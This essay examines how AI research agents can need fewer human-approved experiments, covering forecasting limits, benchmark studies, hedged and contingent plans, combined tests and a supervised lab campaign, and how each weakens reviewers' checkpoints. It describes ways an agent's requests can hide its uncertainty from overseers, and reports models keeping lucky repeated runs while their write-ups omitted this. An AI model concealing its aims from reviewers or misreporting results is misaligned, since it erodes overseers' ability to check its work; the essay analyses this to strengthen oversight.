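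Some predictions are out of reach however much an AI thinks. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for the research group AI Impacts, make this argument from chaos theory. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. Detailed weather forecasts are useful for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess from historical averages. If an initial error *δ* doubles every *d* days, it reaches the largest tolerable error *Δ* after

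$$T = d \log_2\left(\frac{\Delta}{\delta}\right)$$

If a forecast's error doubles daily, measurements ten times as precise extend the forecast by only 3.3 days, and measurements a thousand times as precise extend it by about ten days. Some uncertainty at the atomic scale always remains, so an AI can't extend the forecast indefinitely.

Chaos limits what tests can reveal too. A trial of a chaotic system shows what happened once, and the next trial may go differently. Repeated trials can reveal the statistics of the system's behaviour, which are often predictable, although Heninger and Johnson note that in some systems even the statistics change unpredictably. Engineers can also design around chaos. For example, water may flow turbulently through a pipe but still come out of the tap reliably. Chaos is therefore a good reason to keep measuring a system while it runs, but it doesn't ensure that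 an agent will ask for a trial beforehand.

### Fewer tests per success in biology

In biology, agents can now succeed with few tests, but rarely with none. In its first round, the aptamer campaign tested about ten new myoglobin designs for each one that bound. By the third round, it tested about three. Antibody design also needs fewer tests now. In 2025, Chai Discovery reported that its Chai-2 model had designed up to 20 antibodies or similar small proteins for each of 52 targets. About 16% of the designs bound, and half the targets had at least one binder after a single round of tests.

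At these success rates, a company can order fewer designs from the laboratory, but it still has to test some. At 16%, a company that picked one design and skipped the laboratory would be wrong 84% of the time. Binding is also only the first thing a drug has to do. A reviewer in this field can still expect requests for experiments, and a list of 20 proteins is much easier to read than a list of 1,450 DNA strands.

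Cheaper tests can lead a team to run more experiments. GPT-5 and Ginkgo's robots ran more than 36,000 reactions over six rounds, on 480 plates that the model designed. They brought the cost of a test protein down to $422 per gram, from the $698 that Jewett's laboratory had reported. The robots made each test so cheap that the team had little reason to run fewer. People had set the objective and the limits at the start, so the number of approvals did not have to grow with the number of reactions.

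Existing data also helped, but nobody can say how much. Buntz reports that the largest improvement came in the third round, when the team gave GPT-5 internet access, analysis tools and the Jewett laboratory's paper, but the team also improved the DNA template and the cell extract in that round. Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty doubts that biologists will ever be able to do without laboratory experiments, and acknowledges that this is controversial. Ginkgo has a financial interest in the question because it sells laboratory work, but the hit rates above support Shetty's view for now.

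### How well AI agents choose and predict experiments

In AI research, experiments are computations, and agents can already do much of the thinking they require. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models choose experiments on eight unpublished research tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist adversarial prompts. The model under test described each experiment in words, and a separate agent, the same in every run, wrote the code and carried out the experiment on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor. Each run could use up to 40 hours of processor time and last up to 120 hours.

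Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to attempt the tasks under the same conditions and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). At that efficiency, a model would reach a score in about 17 hours that took the expert 40. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores have improved more slowly, doubling relative to the experts' every 14.6 months.

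The study also tested whether models could predict results, the skill that would let them skip experiments. For each of 1,173 proposed experiments, the models saw a description and the scores of earlier experiments in the same run, and had to predict the new score. Guessing that the score would stay the same gave an average error of 0.61 on the study's scale. A perfect forecaster would still have had an error of at least 0.21, because repeating an experiment gives slightly different results. The best models have closed about half the gap between those figures. If the trend continues, they will close 90% of it by around October 2030.

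More efficient agents won't necessarily make fewer requests. In TasteVal, every run continued until its budget ran out, so the better models achieved more with the same resources. A reviewer of such agents would see fewer experiments per result, but perhaps as many in total as before.

When Jaffe and Sherburn let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, write and run its own code, it made roughly three times as many training runs as when it had to describe each experiment to another agent. It did about equally well either way, reaching 0.80 times the experts' efficiency with its own code and 0.84 times when it worked through the other agent. The two arrangements differed in other ways, including who could see the code and how much reasoning the coding agent used, so the extra step may not explain the whole difference.

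The models were worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was real. The strongest human researchers began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, the number that sets the random parts of a run. An agent that skips these repeats saves computing time but may base its next step on a chance result. Jaffe and Sherburn also caution that their tasks have quick, clear scores and fit on one processor. When they withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

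Agents did worse on a harder test, which *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises. The research group Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of processor time each, without internet access, to invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing the technique. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after an adjustment for the extra time its own method took, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training did better but still did not match the human method. Agents that can't match it with thousands of dollars' worth of experiments are unlikely to match it by thinking alone.

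Both models also repeated near-identical training runs and kept the lucky results. If scores vary by chance between runs with a standard deviation of about one point, the best of ten runs will on average be 1.5 points above the true level, even if the new method does nothing. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Someone reading the cluster's job list could have seen ten almost identical runs. An agent's conclusions are easier to judge alongside a record of everything it ran.

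### Whether thinking can replace computing time

Economists have tried to estimate how far AI research can replace experiments with thought. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula for combining two inputs:

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

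*F* is total research effort, *K* is computing power for research, and *L* is thinking by people or AI. The weight *γ* sets the relative importance of computing. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how readily one input can replace the other. If *σ* is above 1, enough extra thinking can make up for any shortage of computing. If it is below 1, a shortage of computing eventually limits research no matter how much thinking is added.

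Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how the ratio of computing to staff changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing. With *K* as raw computing power, they estimated *σ* at 2.58, which makes thinking and computing good substitutes. When they instead defined *K* as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the estimate was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which means that extra thinking is useless without more experiments. The results differ because computing became much cheaper over the decade, while experiments near the size of the largest models became more expensive.

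The difference would matter a lot to anyone relying on requests for computing time. Suppose the two inputs start out equal and have equal weights. With *σ* at 2.58, an agent that lost half its computing time could keep up the same research effort by doing about 1.6 times as much thinking. An agent that lost all of it would need to do 3.1 times as much. With *σ* at zero, losing half the computing time would halve the research effort, and extra thinking would not help. No company in the data came close to doing research without computing, so the 3.1 figure is not a forecast.

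The data can't show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites another estimate for OpenAI in the same year, in which 90% of its research and development computing went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Differences in definition may explain part of the large gap between a ratio of one to three and one of nine to one. The paper, whose co-authors include Whitfill and Wu, calls their earlier findings inconclusive and asks AI companies to publish what they spend on experimental computing.

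Newer work has not produced a better figure. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves computing for experiments out of its model and considers only the question of when AI labour can replace human labour. Ho and Whitfill, in an essay for Epoch AI, argue that the debate relies on weaker data than most people realise and that experiments are now the best way to improve it. A company could, for instance, give similar research teams different amounts of computing time and compare their progress.

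### Where checkpoints survive

An agent can most easily do without tests where people have already taken the relevant measurements or where simulators have long proved accurate, as in circuit design and some robot control software. Reviewers in these fields may see nothing until the agent presents a finished product. Small experiments on AI models lose their points of human oversight for a different reason, which is that the agent can often run them on a processor it already controls.

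Agents will probably have to keep requesting laboratory experiments for longer when they need to know how particular new molecules behave, as in the aptamer campaign, or when they are building a new kind of machine. The same is probably true of very large training runs. An agent can't easily obtain thousands of processors without someone noticing, and if the lower of Whitfill and Wu's estimates is right, it can't replace those runs with reasoning.

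A field can lose checkpoints over time because each measurement adds to the data that may make later ones unnecessary, as happened with protein structures. An oversight rule that depends on a steady flow of test requests could therefore weaken without anyone changing it. People can still require review before a design is first made or used. For example, an agent that has designed a molecule entirely by reasoning usually still needs someone to synthesise it. But the reviewer must then judge the complete design at once, without the intermediate requests that would have explained it.

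### What an untested result should have to show

Before anyone uses an untested result, the agent should list the assumptions behind it, say how likely each is to hold, and describe what would happen if that assumption were false. The agent should also show that its method predicts observations it was not fitted to, as Einstein's theory did with Mercury's orbit. For a simulation, those observations should come from conditions close to those in which people will use the result. A simulator that has proved accurate for each part of a system separately may still be wrong about how the parts behave together.

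The agent's stated confidence also needs a track record to support it. Some agents already produce material for such a record. In a variant of TasteVal that made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, the model commonly wrote down numerical predictions before the results came in and listed what would make it stop an experiment early. Reviewers could compare such predictions with the outcomes. They could also randomly select some of the tests that the agent considered unnecessary and have someone run them.

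A short record of success is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. An agent that is right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of passing 20 such checks without an error, and one that is right 85% of the time still has a 4% chance. Ruling out an error rate above one in twenty, at the usual 5% significance level, takes 59 successes in a row. If a failure would cost 1,000 and the test costs 5, skipping the test makes sense only if the agent is wrong less than one time in 200, and showing that takes 598 successes in a row on similar problems. Few agents will have such a record in a new field, so running the test will usually be cheaper when the stakes are like these.

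## Designs that work whatever the answer turns out to be

An agent that can't predict the result of a test may still be able to skip the test. It can use a contingency-hedged design, which is a plan or device built to work under several possible answers, so nobody has to find out first which one is true. For example, a traveller who packs both an umbrella and sunglasses doesn't need to check the forecast.

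Three kinds of hedging can leave a reviewer with fewer chances to look at the research. A conformant plan uses a fixed set of actions that works in every case the planner has considered, and nobody observes anything along the way. A contingent plan includes tests but specifies in advance what to do after each result. With general-purpose apparatus, people approve the equipment before the agent chooses its tests. The terms "conformant" and "contingent" come from AI planning, the branch of computer science that studies how programs can find actions that lead to a goal.

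### Plans that need no observation

Palacios and Geffner (2014), in *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width*, define a conformant plan as a sequence of actions that would work as an ordinary plan from every possible starting state:

$$\pi \text{ is conformant} \iff \pi \text{ reaches } G \text{ from every } s \in S_0$$

Here *π* is the sequence of actions, *G* is the goal, and *S*₀ is the set of starting states that the planner considers possible.

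*Conformant Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti and Roveri, 2011) illustrates the idea with a version of a standard puzzle. One of two packages contains an armed bomb. Dunking a package in a toilet disarms any bomb inside but may clog the toilet, and a clogged toilet can't take another package until someone flushes it. The plan must end with a disarmed bomb and a clear toilet, without any information about which package holds the bomb or whether the toilet is already clogged. The solution is to flush, dunk the first package, flush, dunk the second, and flush again.

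This plan works from all four possible starting states. At the end the bomb is harmless, but nobody knows which package it was in. A planner who could look would need at most three steps, so the blind plan takes at least two more. A request to X-ray the packages would also have told a reviewer that the planner suspected a bomb. The blind plan includes no such request, so the reviewer has to infer the suspicion from the dunking.

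Some problems have no conformant plan. In an example from *Answer Set Planning* (2022), a security robot must make sure that a window is locked after 9 p.m. It knows that the window is shut, but not whether it is locked. Flipping the lock locks an unlocked window and unlocks a locked one, so no fixed number of flips works in both cases and the robot has to look. A reviewer can expect a request for a test when the right action under one answer does damage under another.

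Palacios and Geffner note that few practical problems are purely conformant, and that even verifying that a plan works in every case is computationally hard. Thirty yes-or-no unknowns allow more than a billion starting states, too many for a reviewer to check. However, they prove that for a large class of problems, a plan that works from every state in a much smaller critical set also works from the rest. A reviewer could ask an agent to list these critical states. The proof assumes exact, known rules, which laboratory work seldom has, so in a laboratory the list would help the reviewer decide what to check but would not guarantee that the plan works.

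### Ten guesses and no test

*If Anyone Builds It* describes building for the ten best guesses at once as one way to save time. Suppose an agent has ten competing guesses about how a new material behaves, with probabilities of 0.30, 0.18, 0.12, 0.09, 0.07, 0.05, 0.04, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.02, which add up to 0.93. Without any test, a device that handles all ten has a 93% chance of working, compared with 30% for a device built around the best guess alone. The remaining 7% covers possibilities the agent didn't think of or left out.

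Whether the agent should hedge or test depends on how much each reduces its expected payoff. Suppose a working device is worth 100, a failed one is worth nothing, and each guess the device covers subtracts 1 from the payoff. All ten guesses are then worth covering, and the agent can expect 93 − 10 = 83. If a perfect test first identified the true guess, the agent would build for that guess alone, or build nothing if all ten were false, and could expect about 92. So it should ask for the test only if asking subtracts less than about 9. With the figures used earlier for a request, the agent would ask if review were quick (a loss of 5) and would build the ten-way device if review were slow (a loss of 15).

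Now suppose that covering each guess subtracts 6 from the expected value. Only the five most likely guesses are then worth including, and the untested device has a 76% chance of working and an expected value of 46. Running the test would raise the expected value to about 87, so the agent should ask to run it even if review is slow.

The example assumes that the agent has already narrowed the possibilities to a short list. In the online debate about nanotechnology, one participant suggested that a superintelligence could make progress without experiments by splitting a problem into cases and working on each. The sceptic replied that human engineers are already very good at this and that it isn't what holds them back. The sceptic also thought that millions of rules for simulating molecules might partly match the published chemistry, with no way to tell which were right. If a million such rules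 were equally likely, and each required a different device, covering ten of them would give a 0.001% chance of success. The chance is better if many of the rules give the same predictions for the behaviour that matters. Even so, an agent usually needs earlier measurements to narrow a million candidates to ten.

### What hedging costs, and when it shows

A hedged design usually performs worse than one made by someone who knows the answer. In the greenhouse example, steady watering is a hedge because it scores the same whether or not the tomatoes tolerate drought. The drought test was worth exactly as much as steady watering loses compared with knowing the answer. In other designs, hedging adds steps, weight or materials. Each additional subsystem can also interfere with the others, so the builders have more to check.

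A design's extra parts can alert a reviewer to what the agent was unsure about. If only one of ten guesses can be true, a device that covers all ten contains parts for nine situations that will never arise. The reviewer can reconstruct much of the list of guesses by asking what each part is for and when the device would fail without it. If the agent had requested a test, the reviewer could have learned similar information from the request before the agent settled on a design.

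Reviewers can't see every hedge. Steady watering, for example, looks like any other watering schedule. A program that handles ten conditions may be only a few dozen lines longer than one that handles a single condition. Engineers also routinely add spare parts and safety margins to protect against breakdowns, so a reviewer who finds a redundant part has a reason to ask about it but little reason to be suspicious.

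### Plans that branch on results

When the right action depends on the answer, the plan must include an observation. *Causal Belief Decomposition for Planning with Sensing* (2019) defines contingent planning as conformant planning with a sensor model, which specifies what the planner might observe after each action. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) distinguishes actions that change the world from sensing actions, which only reveal whether something is true. A complete contingent plan is a tree that branches wherever the next action depends on an observation. Clinical trials with planned adaptations use the same idea.

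Suppose a campaign depends on ten yes-or-no unknowns, and the plan tests each one in turn. The answers can combine in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways, so a single approval can cover up to 1,024 branches. A reviewer who spent one minute on each branch would need about 17 hours, though any actual run follows only one. If the agent came back after every test, the reviewer would have ten short reviews to do, each with the earlier results in hand. Approving the whole plan in advance requires one very long review instead, which the reviewer will probably skim.

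Many plans are simpler because each answer settles one separate choice, such as which of two solvents to use in a particular step. Ten rules are enough to describe a plan with ten such choices. The reviewer still has to consider whether choices that are safe individually are safe together, and ten choices make 45 pairs.

NASA researchers have looked for ways to limit the branching. Meuleau and Smith (2012) explain in *Optimal Limited Contingency Planning* that daily plans for a Mars rover are best kept simple, because scientists and operators on Earth have to understand and modify them and have limited time to simulate them in detail. Their algorithm finds the best plan with no more than *k* branch points. When *k* is zero, it finds the best plan that makes no observations. For larger values of *k*, it also calculates how good the best plan would be with fewer branch points. A reviewer could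 therefore see how much each extra branch point improves the plan and refuse those that add little.

A reviewer who wants to read every possible ending of a plan should limit the total number of branch points rather than the number on each path. If every branch point has two outcomes, a plan with ten branch points in total has 11 possible endings, while a plan with ten on every path has 1,024.

Some agents never write out the tree. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* describes online replanners, programs that plan using assumed values for whatever they don't know. They follow the plan until an observation contradicts it, then make a new one. Whoever approved the original plan has not seen the new one, so a laboratory that wants a checkpoint there has to require the agent to submit the new plan for approval.

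### How GPS satellites allowed for relativity

Engineers of the Global Positioning System (GPS) hedged against an uncertain theory, though popular accounts differ about how. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the satellites had two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't, and present this as an example of designing for both possibilities when unsure which is right.

Relativity makes a clock in a GPS orbit run about 445 parts per trillion faster than one on the ground, enough to cause navigation errors of more than 11 km within a day. In *Relativity and the Global Positioning System* (2002), the physicist Neil Ashby writes that before the first satellite launched in 1977, people knew its clock would need an offset but were unsure of the offset's size and even its sign. Engineers therefore built in adjustable frequency synthesisers with enough range to cover every possibility.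 They ran the satellite's caesium clock for three weeks and measured a shift of 442.5 parts per trillion, within 1% of the prediction.

Kaiser (2026), in *Secret Clocks*, a history of the dispute over relativity in GPS, gives a slightly different account of the same satellite, NTS-2. Some engineers doubted that relativity would matter in practice, so they included a switch as a compromise. It let ground controllers command the onboard computer to change its reported clock rate by the predicted amount, and cancel the change if the effect failed to appear. Kaiser says the team measured the same 442.5 parts per trillion over the first two hundred days, whereas Ashby mentions three weeks. After the controllers sent the command, the satellite's reported time kept pace with clocks on the ground.

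In both accounts, the engineers measured first and adjusted afterwards, so this is a contingent plan. Two clocks would still have required a measurement, to determine which of the two times a receiver should use.

The hedge also showed what the engineers were unsure about. Anyone who inspected the satellite before launch could have asked why its clock rate was adjustable, and learned that a measurement was coming and what the engineers would do after each result. After the measurement settled the question, engineers gave later satellites a fixed offset before launch. Ashby later found that this offset left out a small contribution from the Earth's rotation, and the specification took eight years to change.

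### Equipment approved before its experiments

Yudkowsky and Soares use space probes to show how people behave when experiments are very expensive. Engineers fit as many experiments as they can into a probe, and include general equipment that people can control from Earth, so that scientists can try new ideas later without launching another spacecraft.

A patient reviewer could in principle read all 1,024 branches of a plan before approving it. Reviewers can't do the same for general-purpose equipment, because when they approve it, nobody has yet thought of some of the experiments it will run. They can ask only what the equipment is able to do, which is fairly limited for a camera but includes almost any computation small enough to fit on a graphics card.

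Reviewers may want to ask why an agent has requested more versatile equipment than its task needs. If an agent wants to weigh tomatoes, for example, it needs a scale, and a reviewer should question a request for a chemical analyser. But a laboratory can have good reasons to buy versatile equipment, because it rarely knows everything it will want to measure over the next ten years.

People can also keep a checkpoint by reviewing how an agent uses the equipment. A Mars rover carries general instruments, but people on Earth analyse and simulate its plans, as Meuleau and Smith describe. They can do this because the rover depends on them for its plans. An agent that can send its own commands to an instrument doesn't depend on people in this way, unless the laboratory puts a checkpoint between the agent and the instrument.

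### Approving a campaign in Toronto

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, November 2026) describes a campaign on a real instrument at a University of Toronto laboratory, in which a researcher approved a set of limits and an agent then chose individual measurements within them. The campaign aimed to find which oxidant works best for joining pairs of *p*-toluidine molecules into a compound in the azo dye family. The agent proposed six oxidant systems at four strengths each, and chemists reviewed the design. People then mixed the 24 reactions and four controls by hand in 28 wells of a plastic plate.

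The agent's job was to measure what the reactions had produced, using an instrument that separates a mixture and weighs its molecules. Each injection put a tiny sample from one well into the instrument. Before the campaign, the agent drafted limits covering the objective, the measure of success, the permitted wells, the instrument method, the volume per injection and the maximum number of injections, which was initially 20. The researcher approved these limits once and separately switched on the agent's permission to act.

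From then on the agent could choose wells without further approval, while software checked each submission against the limits. The agent could not reach the instrument directly, approve its own campaign, pick a well outside the list or delete records.

Nobody could have read every path the agent might take, because there are about 8 × 10²⁴ ways to choose 20 of 28 wells in order. But every path consisted of repeating the same low-risk action, drawing a fraction of a microlitre from a mixture that people had already made. A reviewer can reasonably approve a campaign like this by considering the worst thing the agent could do within its limits.

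The campaign used 20 injections, 16 on wells that the agent had not yet measured and four on repeats. The agent had made 11 single injections before the campaign was approved, and these didn't count towards the limit. Of the 28 wells, 26 gave usable data. Potassium permanganate was clearly the best oxidant, and the best wells of the next three systems gave only about 7% to 8% as much product signal as the top well. Three chemists agreed with the agent's identification of the product, and a reference sample confirmed it.

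The longest period without a message from the researcher lasted 8 hours and 27 minutes. In that time the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. If each submission had needed approval, a reviewer would have received a request about every 39 minutes. Someone on duty could manage that rate, but they would have had to be available for the whole period.

In 465 tool calls, the software refused or deferred 12 requests, all within the first 52 minutes:

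| Reason for refusing or deferring the request | Number |
|---|---|
| The well was already in the queue | 3 |
| The agent repeated an identical call | 3 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The experiment already had a campaign | 2 |
| The researcher had not switched on the agent's permission to act | 1 |
| The instrument's queue was full | 1 |

Only one of these refusals made the agent wait for a person's permission. The agent then posted its request in the shared project room, where the researcher could review it. Most of the others prevented duplicates or conflicts over the instrument. The short list is evidence that the agent mostly stayed within its limits, but we can learn little from it about whether those limits were good.

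One of the limits also changed without formal approval. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked the agent to measure every well and raised the maximum from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went directly into the campaign's record. It did no harm, since the researcher wanted it and the campaign used only 20 injections. But the software enforces whatever limit is in the record, so a laboratory has to protect that record as carefully as the approval step. It also needs to give researchers a way to amend approved campaigns, or they will go around the approval process.

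### How the budget changed the agent's choices

Because the researcher had asked for every well, the physical campaign couldn't show how well the agent would choose if it had to leave some out. Liu and colleagues tested this in 23 simulated campaigns, with budgets from 1 to 28 injections. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, picked wells as before, but a simulated instrument returned the stored measurements from the physical campaign.

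With one or two injections, the agent never identified the best well. With four, it succeeded in two campaigns out of three, and with eight or more it succeeded every time. Under tight budgets it typically reached the best well at about its seventh injection, while a random order would take 14.5 on average. When it had 28 injections, enough for the whole plate, it worked through the wells in sequence and reached the best one at the 21st, about the same as going row by row, which would have reached it at the 20th.

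Liu and colleagues conclude that a budget affects how an agent searches as well as how much it can do, and that an expert should set it deliberately. The choices made under a tight budget are probably also more useful to a reviewer. An agent with eight injections has to start with the wells it predicts will be most informative, so its order gives some indication of its hypotheses and aims, which measuring everything in sequence would not. However, a tight budget weakens the results, since the agent reliably ranked all six oxidant systems only with 12 or more injections.

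The evidence for this effect is thin because the team ran the 28-injection budget only once, and the whole study used one plate and one model. Random selection is also a weak comparison, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, because a simple rule or a standard optimisation method could also have exploited the plate's layout.

The researchers did not use the emergency stop during the campaign, and they have not tested a campaign that pauses for human review when something undesirable happens. They describe their checks as operational rather than chemical. The software checks whether a request uses an approved method and whether the instrument is free, but not whether the experiment is hazardous. They suggest adding a separate chemical-safety agent to assess hazards before anyone approves the limits.

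That assessment mattered less in this campaign because people had seen the agent's proposal when they designed and mixed the reactions. Liu and colleagues next want the agent to choose new conditions during a campaign, which an operator or approved automation would then prepare. Whoever approves such a campaign will have to set limits on mixtures before the agent proposes them.

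## Tests that answer many questions at once

A reviewer may also see fewer requests because an agent combines its experiments. A multiplexed test is one experiment whose data answer many questions. Scientists have used such tests for about a century because the tests save time and materials and sometimes reveal things that separate tests would miss. But one approval can cover dozens of questions, including some that nobody has thought of yet.

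### Changing several things at once

Suppose the greenhouse agent is testing how three changes affect the taste of tomatoes: a dry finish, extra light and a new fertiliser. It could test each change on its own, growing four plants as usual and four more with each change. This takes 16 plants, and each estimate compares four plants with four others.

A factorial design tries every combination instead. Three changes, each made or not made, give 2³ = 8 combinations, with one plant for each. To measure the effect of light, the agent compares the four plants that had extra light with the four that didn't. Both groups had the dry finish and the fertiliser equally often, so those effects cancel out. The agent can reuse the same eight plants to measure the effects of the dry finish and the fertiliser, again comparing four with four, so it needs half as many plants.

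A factorial design can also detect interactions, in which the effect of one change depends on another. If the dry finish improves taste only under extra light, the 16-plant trial would not show it, because no plant had both. The statistician Ronald Fisher was an early advocate of combined tests. In *The arrangement of field experiments* (1926), he argued that a carefully planned set of questions would get better answers than following the common advice to ask one question at a time.

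A reviewer can read a factorial design fairly easily, because the request has to list the changes. But the data can answer more questions than the list suggests. The eight tomato plants give estimates of three separate effects, three two-way interactions and one three-way interaction. A full design with seven changes takes 128 runs and gives estimates of 127 effects, of which the request would list only seven.

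### Fractions and aliases

Full designs soon become too large. In an example from ReliaSoft's *Experiment Design and Analysis Reference*, eight changes take 256 runs. Those runs are enough to estimate 8 separate effects, 28 two-way interactions and 219 interactions among three or more changes, but interactions among three or more seldom matter much. Researchers therefore often use a fractional design, which runs only some of the combinations. One such design, in MathWorks' *Fractional Factorial Designs*, tests seven changes in eight runs instead of 128.

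The drawback of these tests is aliasing, where the data cannot separate certain effects from one another. Rocke (2025), in *Fractional Factorial Designs*, gives a simple case in which a chemist always uses less catalyst at the higher temperature. If the yield changes, the chemist can't tell whether the temperature or the catalyst caused the change.

Aliasing is harder to spot in a better design. Suppose the greenhouse agent grows only four of its eight combinations:

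| Plant | Dry finish | Extra light | Fertiliser | Taste score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | Yes | 6 |
| 2 | Yes | No | No | 6 |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | 6 |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 9 |

Suppose also that the fertiliser does nothing, and that the dry finish adds three points, but only under extra light. The plants with fertiliser average 7.5 and the others average 6. The fertiliser appears to add 1.5 points because plants got it only when they had both of the other changes or neither. NIST's *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, describes the same design, in which the effect of the third change can't be separated from the interaction of the first two.

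Growing the other four combinations would show that fertiliser makes no difference on average, since the average over all eight plants is 6.75 with fertiliser and 6.75 without. If the agent asks to grow them, the reviewer learns that it doubts the fertiliser result. But if the agent assumes that interactions are negligible, it makes no request, and the reviewer may never hear about the assumption.

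Larger designs leave more of these judgements to the analysis. The lecture notes *Fractional factorial designs* describe a test of five changes, A to E, in 16 runs. The interaction of B with C is aliased with that of D with E. If their combined estimate is large, the analyst has to decide which pair is responsible, and the reviewer who approved the 16 runs has no part in that decision.

Aliasing can also help a reviewer. Designers can usually choose which effects to alias, and the textbook chapter *Fractional Factorial Experiments* presents two construction methods that minimize aliasing between important effects. A reviewer can therefore ask which effects a design avoids aliasing with each other, because the agent probably cares about those.

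However, fractional designs make the resources spent on a test a weaker sign of how much the result matters to the agent. An eight-run design can test up to seven changes, so an agent studying four can add a fifth without adding a run. A reviewer can therefore infer little from the fifth change about how much its result matters to the agent, but can still ask how the change relates to the stated aim.

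### Pooled samples

Another way to combine tests is to mix the samples. Dorfman (1943), in *The Detection of Defective Members of Large Populations*, proposed this for the blood tests used to screen US military recruits for syphilis. The laboratory would mix blood from several men and test the mixture. A negative result would clear all of them, and after a positive result the laboratory would test each man separately.

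For *N* samples in pools of *n*, when each sample has a probability *p* of being positive, the expected number of tests is

$$E(T) = \frac{N}{n} + N\left[1 - (1-p)^n\right]$$

The first term is the number of pools. The second is the expected number of retests, because the expression in brackets is the chance that a pool contains at least one positive sample.

If a laboratory tests 1,000 samples in pools of 10, and 1% of samples are positive on average, the first round takes 100 tests. Each pool has a 9.6% chance of being positive, so the laboratory can expect to retest about 96 samples in the second round, for a total of about 196 tests instead of 1,000. Dorfman gives 11 as the best pool size at this rate, but it saves only about a twentieth of a test compared with 10.

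Pooling saves many tests only when positives are rare. When 10% of samples are positive, the best pool size is four, and pooling saves 41% of the tests. When 30% are positive, it saves only 1%. The test must also be able to detect one positive sample diluted by the rest of its pool, which Dorfman says the syphilis tests could do.

Dorfman's procedure has a checkpoint between its two rounds, when the laboratory decides which samples to retest. *Group Testing with Error Correction* describes non-adaptive testing, which removes this checkpoint because the laboratory fixes all the pools in advance and runs them in parallel. Suppose exactly one of the 1,000 samples is positive. The laboratory numbers the samples from 0 to 999 and writes each number in binary, with ten digits. The first pool contains every sample whose first digit is 1, the second every sample whose second digit is 1, and so on.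 Reading each positive result as 1 and each negative result as 0 gives the binary number of the positive sample.

This takes ten tests and one round, but the test must be very sensitive because each pool mixes about 500 samples. It's also harder to review than an ordinary request, in which each test answers a question about one sample. Here a reviewer can learn almost nothing about any one sample from a single result, and needs the numbering scheme to understand what the laboratory is trying to find out.

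### How few rounds an agent needs

Combining tests into rounds would make an agent do much worse if it had to see each result before choosing the next test. Mathematicians have studied how much it loses by waiting until the end of a round for results, using a model called the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. The agent has a fixed list of options and uses one on each trial. Each use gives a random reward, and the agent doesn't know which option has the highest average reward. Its regret is the difference between the total reward it would expect from always using the best option and the total it can expect from its actual choices.

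In the batched version, the agent sees results only at the end of each batch. Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015), in *Batched bandit problems*, had clinical trials in mind, where doctors treat groups of patients together and may wait months for results. They analysed a choice between two treatments. Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extended the result to any number of options. They proved that for *K* options, *T* trials and *M* batches, there is a strategy whose expected regret satisfies

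$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] \le \mathrm{polylog}(K,T)\cdot\sqrt{K}\;T^{\frac{1}{2-2^{1-M}}}$$

The polylog term stands for factors that grow only as powers of logarithms. The proof assumes that payoffs are independent, that each option's payoffs are normally distributed with variance 1 and a fixed mean, and that no option is worse than the best by more than √*K*. The agent must know *T* in advance. The proof extends easily to other payoffs without extreme outliers.

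In each batch, the agent tries all the remaining options equally often, then drops those that are clearly worse. In the last batch, it uses only the option with the best record. Gao and colleagues also proved that no strategy can do much better with the same number of batches, even one that adjusts the size of each batch as results come in.

With one batch, the exponent is 1, so regret can grow in proportion to the number of trials. As batches are added, the exponent falls quickly towards one half, the best possible even for an agent that sees every result immediately. The table shows this for two options and a million trials, omitting constant factors. The last column includes the logarithmic factors that Perchet and colleagues derived.

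| Batches | Regret, without log factors | Regret, with log factors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | |
| 2 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2,700 | 3,900 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 2,700 |
| 5 | 1,250 | 2,300 |
| 1,000,000 (one trial each) | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Perchet and colleagues show that about log₂(ln *T*) batches are enough to match the best possible growth rate. That is 3.8, or about four batches, for a million trials, and only one more batch for a trillion.

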